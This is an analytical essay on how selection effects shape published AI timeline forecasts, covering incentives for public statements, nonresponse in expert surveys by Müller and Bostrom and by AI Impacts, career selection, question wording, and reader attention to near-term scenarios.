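Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates near enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon. If so, the predicted wait for AI would stay about the same as the years passed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* does find similar waits in public statements made before and after 2000. AI Impacts still considers the evidence for this motive weak, because a reasonable forecaster's uncertainty can also look much the same after some years without AI. The idea that people predict AI within their own lifetimes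 has even less support. If they did, older forecasters would give nearer dates, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of only −0.017 between age and the predicted wait.

### Whether early dates attract money

Someone raising money wants the audience to act on the forecast, whether or not it turns out to be accurate. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave such partisan forecasters out of their model, but *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later added bias to the same framework.

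In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that financial incentives make published AI timelines too short. Entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects raise more funds, and an AI project is worth more if success is near. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The Human Brain Project, which he founded, received €1.3 billion from the European Union, by her account. She thought fear of a rival succeeding first had a similar effect, because it justifies spending now. She also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. These executives have a financial interest in early dates, but they may also have gone into technology because they already expected rapid progress.

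Taylor believed that people who doubted early dates were punished for saying so. AI researchers had shunned Hubert Dreyfus after he criticised the methods of the 1960s, and she saw similar treatment of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning. Several people who replied disputed the comparison. They thought researchers objected to Marcus because he claimed credit for points that others accepted, or because he implied that serious people thought AGI was close. If they were right, his treatment isn't evidence that the field punished people for predicting late dates.

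Several people objected to the argument about funding. One agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits. Another replied that non-profits and universities have incentives too, since their advice is worth more if a technology is both promising and dangerous. That gives them a reason to call AI important, but they can do so without giving an early date. A third said that someone who claims AGI is very far away, but that narrower AI will have profound effects, gets most of the benefits of hype and avoids the awkward questions.

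The most general objection was that anyone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates, so Taylor's shouldn't change anybody's mind. Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written the opposite essay, and that describing one pressure is useful even without measuring the others. She accepted that people also feel pressure to conform to mainstream opinion, including its medium and long timelines. Her essay therefore gives a good reason to expect some bias towards early dates among people who need investors, but doesn't show which way forecasters as a whole are biased. The critic suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would test for bias more directly than listing incentives.

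Six years later, one participant admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. Whatever their incentives, the people who promoted AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it. This shows the risk of treating a motive for making a claim as evidence against the claim. The admission doesn't vindicate any particular date, though, because the participant still thought that "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what those people were promoting.

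### Reasons to keep an early date quiet

A person may expect AI soon because they have noticed that two techniques would work well together. Saying so could prompt somebody to combine them. One reply to Taylor compared this with the period before nuclear weapons, when scientists had good reason not to discuss in public whether a bomb was possible. Taylor was suspicious of such secrecy because outsiders cannot check the reasons behind the claim. She quoted a colleague who had reacted with "Wow, that's a really good lie!" to an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept its reasons private.

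Forecasters can keep their reasons secret and still publish their dates. A participant in the same discussion proposed that they publish their probabilities and state roughly what share of their reasoning they are withholding. But even a date published without reasons can reveal something. Another participant gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with savings that didn't add up. Soviet officials assumed it had a secret use and built their own version to be ready. If a well-informed laboratory announced an unusually early date, its rivals might likewise start looking for the reason.

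Secrecy also makes the public debate lopsided. Suppose one person thinks a dangerous technology is easy to build and another thinks it is hard. The sceptic can publish a detailed case, but the first person can't answer it without explaining how to build the technology, so readers see only the sceptic's side. If the same happens with AI timelines, the strongest arguments for early dates will be the least likely to appear. But outsiders can't check how strong the withheld arguments are, and secrecy also protects weak arguments from criticism.

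Some people fear that publicizing an early date would speed up AI development. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. According to the commenter, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this private. They worried that others would hear that AI was important and get involved without understanding that it was very risky. This is one person's recollection from about seven years later, and the commenter would not disclose the speakers or details. If it is accurate, influential people were keeping early dates private shortly before Open Philanthropy published *Biological Anchors*, which gave a much later median.

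Another commenter, who had observed some of Open Philanthropy's work on timelines, did not believe that the funder had held back early dates until they were respectable. Its report on how computing power might drive a rapid takeoff, which implied shorter timelines than *Biological Anchors*, came out two months after ChatGPT. The commenter reasoned that such reports took more than a year, and that a large organisation could hardly have changed its policy, finished the report and approved it within two months. The commenter also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer because the funder didn't want its grant recipients to adopt its beliefs, a reason for silence that applies to early and late dates alike.

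Others think timelines are a distraction. The same commenter said discussing them often does harm by polarising people and wasting time. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, a participant who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously objected that timelines cause panic and lead people to quibble over the forecasts. People with this view may be worried enough to campaign about AI and still never publish a date, contrary to AI Impacts' assumption that concern leads people to speak.

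The wish to look sober may be more common than any of these motives. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that the field was prone to repeated hype. One reply to Taylor said that researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after disappointed expectations, feared another collapse and saw long timelines as more scientifically respectable. The reply listed statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. These statements show that eminent researchers could give late dates without embarrassment in the late 2010s, but all four may have believed what they said, so the list doesn't show that anyone was hiding an early date.

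Whether people share their forecasts depends largely on their audience. In most professions, someone who predicts AGI within a few years could sound like a crank. Among people who work on AI risk, the pressure may be against late dates instead. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* complains that the community most focused on near dates is insular and closed to even gentle criticism. If both descriptions are right, readers will find too few late dates in online forums about AI risk and too few early ones in academic journals.

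### Comparing statements with surveys

These arguments don't establish how large each effect is, or whether together they make published dates earlier or later. Comparing the dates people volunteer with the dates they give when asked can help answer both questions.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect less selection in surveys. People normally answer whatever a survey asks, so they don't need a surprising view or urgent message to prompt them to speak. Answering takes far less effort than writing a book, and it's usually anonymous, so it's a poor way to get attention. Respondents mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. A larger share of people answer surveys than volunteer forecasts, and those who expect no AI by a given year can say so. Anonymity should also protect people who are embarrassed by their dates, although it wouldn't reassure someone who fears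 that the published average will speed up development.

The comparison uses a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, commissioned from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. The collection originally had 95 entries. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that seemed biased or off topic. It also added some missing entries, bringing the total to 65. It then sorted the people into AGI researchers (who work specifically on general AI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, and compared each group's statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys were Alexander Kruel's interviews with researchers, polls at the AGI-09 and AI@50 conferences, and surveys by Klein, Bainbridge and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

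| Survey | Comparable group in the statements | Median in statements | Median in survey | Survey later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | AI | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | AGI | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 | AGI | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| FHI | AGI and other | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Other and futurist | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
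| AI@50 | AI and other | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Other | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

AI Impacts has described the gap as less than a decade, "on the order of a decade" and, in a separate summary, roughly zero to two decades. It calls the comparison rough and did not try to control for most variables. If the three surveys within range are counted as showing no difference, the surveys' forecasts are 5.6 years later on average, and the median difference is zero.

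Even the average depends heavily on one row, the Bainbridge survey. The comparison uses 2062 as the median for "other" people who made statements since 2000, but elsewhere in the same analysis AI Impacts gives 2101. It doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different sets of people. With 2101, the Bainbridge survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements, and the average gap across the seven surveys would be zero.

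Such instability is unsurprising with so few statements. Those made since 2000 come from 16 AI researchers, 13 AGI researchers, six futurists and six others. If the dates within a group have a standard deviation of 15 years, a median based on 16 people can easily miss the true median by up to nine years, and one based on six people by up to 14. A gap of less than a decade in any one row could therefore be chance. The collection is also a small part of the public predictions that existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 as of 2018, including survey results.

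An older comparison shows a much larger gap between statements and survey answers. All six statements in the collection from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in Donald Michie's 1973 survey of 63 researchers was 50 years. But Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose a much earlier or later date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also found that survey answers were later than statements, but they compared Michie's survey with statements made mostly in recent decades. AI Impacts objects that the circumstances were too different for this comparison to show much about how statements and surveys differ in general.

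Several features of the data could hide a real gap or create a false one:

- Kruel's interviews appear among both the statements and the surveys, which makes the two look more alike than they are.
- When people made statements about a year that happened to be under discussion, AI Impacts recorded that year. Someone who expected AI by 2020 but said only that it would exist by 2060 counts as 2060. This makes the statements look too late, so the true gap may be larger.
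- The median for AI researchers is 18 years later than for AGI researchers, so a survey with a slightly different mix of people could differ from the statements by several years without any selection in who speaks.

Question wording also complicates the comparison. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports on a later AI Impacts survey in which the combined forecast was 29 years among people asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI, and 46 years among those asked for the probability by given years. That 17-year difference is larger than the gap AI Impacts attributes to selection. People who volunteer a forecast usually name a year, so the fairest comparison is with respondents who also had to name one. Comparing statements with the answers of those asked for probabilities would make the statements look far too early even if there were no selection.

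The data are also old. AI Impacts published its analysis of the collection in May 2015 and last updated it in December 2020, before ChatGPT made AI timelines a subject for newspapers and governments. Since then, the rewards for giving an early date have probably grown and the embarrassment has probably shrunk, and both changes would widen the gap. But early dates become less surprising as they become more common, which makes giving one less rewarding. The comparison is weak evidence that public statements gave somewhat early dates in the 2000s and early 2010s, and it is a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

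A better test would survey individuals anonymously, asking whether they have ever stated a date in public, what it was, and whether they have held one back. The share of people at each date who had stated one publicly would give the publication probability directly, and any difference between someone's public and private dates would show how much they had adjusted the forecast for their audience.

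## Which experts are asked and which of them answer

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a forecast, but the organizers choose whom to invite, and most of those invited don't reply. The AI timelines of those on the list may also have influenced their choice of career.

### Optimists in AI research

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* distinguishes what a person knows about AI from everything else that influences their timeline, such as their general optimism and their understanding of how technology has developed in the past. People who are optimistic about AI before they know much about it seem more likely to enter the field, and those who think general intelligence is feasible soon seem more likely to specialise in it. If so, AI researchers would give earlier dates than a random group of people with the same knowledge of AI, and AGI researchers would give earlier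 dates still. The argument applies only to forecasts that depend on personal judgement, as most timelines do.

In the public statements that AI Impacts compared with surveys, the median date AGI researchers gave was about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. People outside AI gave dates several decades later still, though there were very few of them. AI Impacts thinks these gaps are probably an upper limit on the effect of selection, because it can think of several other causes that would widen them and few that would narrow them.

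When optimists leave a group, the average forecast of those who remain is later than the whole group's, which accounts for part of the gap between the optimists and the rest. That part is small when few people leave. Suppose one AI researcher in ten specialises in AGI, and the specialists' dates are on average 20 years earlier than everyone else's. The specialists' average is then 18 years earlier than the whole field's, and the other researchers' average is two years later.

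Expertise could produce the same gap. AGI researchers study the problem directly and may have noticed reasons for early dates that others have missed. They may also have become too hopeful after joining the field, since people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. If career choice alone explained a 20-year gap, the chance of specialising in AGI would have to halve with every 7.8 years added to a person's date, assuming the earlier bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. An effect that strong is more plausible for choosing a career than for deciding whether to publish, since few people would devote their working lives to something they expect long after their deaths.

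Two findings bear on whether early dates reflect expertise or optimism, but neither settles the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that time in the field had no significant effect on the dates people gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Veterans should have given earlier dates if learning about AI led people to early dates, or later ones if experience reduced their optimism. But each group had only 36 to 65 people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of a few years. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people with later dates. Better knowledge should have made their predictions more accurate, and blind optimism should have made them less accurate, but Epoch AI grouped people by their dates, not their careers.

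Career selection distorts the combined forecast only if some careers supply more forecasts than others. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. In the example above, a survey in which half the respondents were AGI specialists would give an average date eight years earlier than one with the same share of AGI specialists as the field.

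Forecast dates can differ greatly between gatherings of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference attended by many prominent AI researchers. Of 123 people who answered, 50 thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for passing a Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two polls asked different questions, so the respondents' careers aren't the only possible reason their answers differed.

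Staff of the leading AI companies may now play the role that AGI specialists played then. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could cause explosive growth. People who doubt explosive growth probably tend to forecast later dates, so a survey's median could depend on how many company researchers it includes.

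### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the same questions to four groups. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, which they defined as machines that can do most human professions. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The medians below are for the 50% chance.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
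|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

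The AGI group's median forecast was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, about half the gap in the public statements. The group also had by far the highest response rate. Its members were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and the combined median was the same as theirs. If every group had answered at the same rate, the combined median would probably have been a few years later.

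The groups with the highest response rates also gave the earliest dates, as one would expect if people who forecast early dates were keener to answer. But Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. The two researchers assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. The difference in response rates could therefore be due to familiarity rather than to opinions about timelines.

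Müller and Bostrom also made their results earlier by leaving answers of "never" out of their medians. Seven people said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI, and 28 said there would never be a 90% chance. Counting the seven as very late dates would hardly change the median for a 50% chance. Counting the 28 the same way would move the median for a 90% chance from 2075 to about the 60th percentile of the years people named. AI Impacts avoids this problem in its 2023 survey by recording "never" as 100 million years.

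Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would not answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI research who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. The invitation had asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile, but it also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*, so sceptics could tell what sort of exercise it was.

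To find out what the majority who hadn't answered thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond. Three replied. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because it already seemed to favor early dates, and the Greek association because they couldn't tell which members had answered.

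The two most-cited authors who replied gave an average date of 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median. The paper lists the answer from the philosophy conference respondent as nine years before that group's mean, which implies 2083, but also as 55 years after its median, which implies 2103. One of these figures must be wrong, but both dates are well after the median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the replies did not support the worry that non-respondents held later dates, but cautioned that the sample was very small.

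Three answers are too few to show whether non-respondents tend to hold later dates than respondents. One of the three was later than the respondents' median, which is consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with anything from 1% to 91% of non-respondents holding later dates than the typical respondent. If 70% of them did, a sample of three would still contain no more than one later date about a fifth of the time. The other 25 of the 28 refused again, and they probably included anyone who shared Dreyfus's view that the questions were a waste of time.

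### What AI Impacts knows about people who did not answer

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite more systematically, by writing to every author it can find from leading AI conferences and journals, although in 2022 it invited only a random half of them. It used NeurIPS and ICML until 2022 and later added four more venues.

| Answers collected | Venues | Number who answered | Response rate | Median date for HLMI |
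|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | Not given here | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

Rates like these are common. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate team surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and heard from 524 of 2,652, or 20%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers that was larger than AI Impacts' own and had a response rate of 4%. Such rates can still hide a large bias. When fewer than half of the people invited answer, their answers alone put no limit on the true median, because everyone who didn't reply could expect a later date than everyone who did. Of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, only the AGI conferences group had a response rate above half.

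The usual check for nonresponse bias is to look up facts about people who didn't answer and compare them with people who did. For the 2016 survey, the researchers compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to find or guess their gender, region, citations, the year they began their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

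Several groups were under-represented. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the dates people gave, but respondents who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

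That imbalance makes the survey's date slightly too late. About 39% of the respondents who reported where they studied had studied in Asia. If people who studied there answered at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of the people asked, and correcting for this would move the average date earlier by less than a year.

In the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023, according to Portfolio. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Because almost a quarter of the respondents had been invited by mistake, the invitation list probably contained many more such people, so the response rate within the target group is uncertain.

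AI Impacts also thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses to find participants. Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot detect this, because researchers who no longer publish are in neither group. If company researchers do forecast earlier dates, the survey's median is later than that of the field as a whole.

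### Why matching characteristics is not enough

Respondents can match non-respondents in every recorded characteristic, such as gender, region and employer, and still have different opinions. Analysts can compare the two groups to see how response rates vary with these characteristics, then correct for the differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups. The corrected result is right only if people with the same characteristics are equally likely to answer whatever median date they would give. Analysts can't check this from the comparison, because they don't know what dates the non-respondents would have given.

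Suppose forecast dates have the same distribution among men and women, in every region, and in both industry and academia. Suppose also that the half of researchers with earlier dates respond 20% of the time, and the half with later dates respond 10% of the time. The overall response rate is then 15%, as it was in 2023, and respondents match non-respondents on gender, region and sector. Yet two-thirds of the responses come from the half with earlier dates. If the dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years, the survey's median is almost five years too early.

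A mismatch in characteristics suggests selection on opinion only if those characteristics are correlated with opinion. In the 2023 survey, most were not. The under-representation of industry and highly cited researchers is therefore less worrying, but a close match would also have been little evidence that respondents' opinions were representative.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many researchers aren't much concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. To guard against this, AI Impacts had offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 it had also tried invitations with different names and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response, though this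 wasn't a careful experiment.

AI Impacts points out that few people can have dropped out because of the questions themselves. Only about 15% of those who looked at the 2023 questions answered none of them, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Most of the nonresponse came earlier, since about 82% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses never opened the survey. Most of them knew about it only from the invitation.

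The vague invitation limits selection bias in the answers about risk more than in the forecast dates. People who find talk of human extinction absurd would not have known that the survey mentioned it, but those who find it pointless to forecast AI progress could decline because the first email made that subject clear. Anyone who followed AI Impacts' links to earlier surveys could also see what kind of questions to expect.

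Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and this share can be used to estimate how much people with strong motives could affect the median. Even if all of this 7.6% gave early dates and none belonged in the sample, removing them would move the median later by less than two years, assuming a normal distribution.

Refusals on principle could have an effect of about the same size. In 2024 AI Impacts let people say why they were declining, and 12 did. Two of them declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected campaigns to slow AI down, and the other expected attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which such motives seemed to account for about 10% of non-respondents, but it doubts that the share is that high. Even if it were, and all of those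 people expected very late dates, the true median would again be less than two years later than the reported one, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

Milder differences in interest are harder to rule out. Many people decline because they have no time, but as AI Impacts acknowledges, some of them might have found the time if they had been more concerned. A large number of busy people who are somewhat less likely to answer if AI seems far away would be enough to produce the five-year error in the example above. The error could also go the other way if people who expect AI soon answer less often because they are busier building it.

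AI Impacts proposes paying some people much more than $50 as a better test, to see whether their answers differ. It has already run part of this experiment. In 2023 it offered payment to a random 5% of its list and no payment to another random 5%, and the group offered payment answered at a substantially higher rate. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two groups' forecast dates would come from the people who answered because of the money. The unpaid group later got the same offer, so only answers from before then would be useful, and there may be too few of them to detect a difference of less than several years.

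Changes from one survey to the next are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. A new bias in who answered could explain this only if people whose dates were 30 years earlier than average had become about 32 times as likely to answer as people whose dates were 30 years later than average. Nothing in the response rates suggests such a change. The addition of four venues doesn't explain the shift either, since dates from authors at those venues differed by about three months from dates given by authors at the original two. Most of the shift was therefore probably a real change of opinion.

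### Experts and superforecasters change places

If optimists become AI experts, experts might forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people outside the field. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they don't need to believe in rapid AI progress.

In 2022, superforecasters and experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. When their predictions are fed into the model from Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, the median date for transformative AI is 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Career selection would produce a gap in this direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, however, the superforecasters' median is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

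This is evidence against any simple rule that experts give earlier dates than outsiders. It says much less about whether career selection exists, because nearly everything else changed as well:

- **The event.** The tournament dates are for transformative AI, and the panel's are for AGI on the institute's strict definition.
- **The method.** The tournament dates come from a model that turns predictions about its inputs into a date. The model can therefore affect the gap between two groups as much as their beliefs about AI do.
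- **The experts.** The panel includes economists as well as computer scientists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An economist has not usually chosen a career on the strength of expecting AI soon.
- **The condition.** The panel's dates count only the worlds in which AGI arrives before 2100.

The old order could even still hold without showing up in medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it does and, if so, a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Suppose another group agreed about that conditional timing but gave only a 60% chance of arrival before 2100. Its conditional median would also be 2050, but it would give only a 45% chance of AGI by 2065, so its unconditional median would be later than 2065, while the experts' is around 2057. Conditional medians are therefore a poor guide to which group expects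 AGI sooner overall, unless both groups give similar chances of it arriving at all.

Superforecasters may also have changed their minds more than experts because they had been more wrong about recent progress, as Todd's comparison suggests. If so, the experts' earlier dates in 2022 reflected knowledge at least as much as optimism.

The experts on the panel have not been too optimistic about the near future either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. This doesn't rule out career selection, which would make the experts more optimistic than they would otherwise have been but could still leave their forecasts too low.

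### How much the question matters

Answers can vary by decades depending on how the question is worded. In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigns each person a version of the question, so differences between the versions can't come from who chose to answer.

The 2023 survey had the same 17-year gap as the 2022 survey between people asked for a number of years and people asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. The reported date of 2047 combines the two. Using only one version of the question would have made the date many years earlier or later, even with the same people and response rate.

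The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. The 2023 respondents put the automation of every task at 2047 and of every occupation at 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years. A third method gave an even earlier date, around 2042. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, and at the same average rate of progress, the median area would get there in 19 years.

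The two questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about all occupations had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid. Sarma and colleagues mention both framing and the over-representation of optimists as weaknesses of expert surveys, but the evidence for framing is much stronger.

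A small change in wording can alter what a forecast number means. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* at first presented such answers as ordinary probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected to this. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute has since corrected the wording.

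The panel's AGI date depends on when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the choice of panellists affects both the forecasts and the event they are forecasting. If the institute recruited more sceptics, the panel might take longer to agree that AGI had arrived, and a forecaster who knew this would sensibly give a later date even if their views on AI hadn't changed.

Selection would have to be extremely strong to match these effects. If forecast dates follow the usual bell curve, moving the median by 69 years would require an expert's chance of answering to halve for every 2.3 years later their forecast is. Even if the dates were twice as spread out, it would have to halve every nine years. The known imbalances among AI Impacts' respondents account for a shift of about one year. A two-to-one difference in response rates between the half of experts with earlier dates and the half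 with later dates accounts for about five years. Among AGI specialists, choice of career accounts for perhaps 20.

These estimates all assume that each person holds one definite date, which a survey either captures or misses. The wording effects make this doubtful. A researcher who would answer 2047 to a question about tasks and 2116 to one about occupations could honestly publish either date, and the size of any selection effect depends on which date counts as the researcher's belief.

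## Why some forecasts are read more than others

A published forecast's effect on opinion depends on how many people read it. A 2025 conversation on a forum about AI risk suggests how far readers' impressions can differ from forecasters' views. One writer proposed that people who feared AI should reconsider if the world still seemed normal in 2028. Another member objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. The writer hadn't known that, because almost everything they heard came from people worried about AGI in the next few years.

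### What near and far dates offer readers

A forecast for the next few years can describe a world that readers recognise. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading AI company has an invented name, OpenBrain, but China steals its model, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. Co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. A near date also affects plans that readers have already made, such as finishing a degree or paying off a mortgage.

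Describing the future world in detail gets harder as the forecast date gets later. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what the world might look like if transformative AI arrived in 2035. Nobody knows who will be running the United States by then, and today's leading AI companies may have failed. The technology may also be different, since large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. A novelist could invent these details, and many people read science fiction set in the far future, but they don't read it as a forecast.

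Late forecasts are also harder to repeat, because honest ones tend to cover a wide range of years. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years ahead. One reader of Ord's essay said that when friends ask about AI, most of them seem to find "between 2030 and 2040" too vague to help.

A forecast that AI will arrive late can offer practical advice. Ord lists work that would be useful if AI takes longer, such as founding organisations, building movements, writing books and doing basic research. He thinks a book started now has a 20% chance of coming out too late, which leaves 80% of its expected value. This advice is useful to someone choosing a career, but it gives nobody a reason to read the essay today rather than next year.

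Adding detail to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. In mid-2025, the models behind *AI 2027* gave roughly a 25–40% chance that AI would be able to outperform the best human coders by the end of 2027. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10–20% chance that AIs would have the particular goals the story assigns them. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be between 2.5% and 8%, before counting any of the story's other details. Lifland and his co-authors accepted this because a specific story gives people something definite to disagree with. But readers who judge how likely a story is by how easily they can picture it will overestimate its chances.

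Readers may also dismiss a very near date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years, and calls it a grave mistake to dismiss this as hype. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal was at first happy to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, and wrote a long critique only because it kept spreading. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay thought that even 2030 would sound like science fiction to most people, and that if 2027 passed uneventfully they would dismiss the forecasters as always wrong.

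### Is twenty years the ideal distance?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. A change predicted for twenty years from now is close enough to matter to readers, but far enough away for them to suppose that the missing breakthroughs will have happened. Shorter forecasts leave less room for that assumption, because a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already. Bostrom added that twenty years may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

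The best-known evidence for this is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from the MIRI collection, which AI Impacts later cut to 65. The most common forecast, made in over a third of the predictions, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions.

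AI Impacts later traced the claim about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. In the cleaned collection, the median forecasts of different groups are decades apart, so forecasters do not all place AI the same number of years away.

The peak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Waiting times can't be negative and have a long tail, so their distribution has to peak somewhere, and a peak around 20 years is unremarkable. In the gamma distribution used earlier, with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 15, about 28% of waits are between 15 and 25 years. That is 27 of 95 predictions, compared with about 32 for the observed third. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

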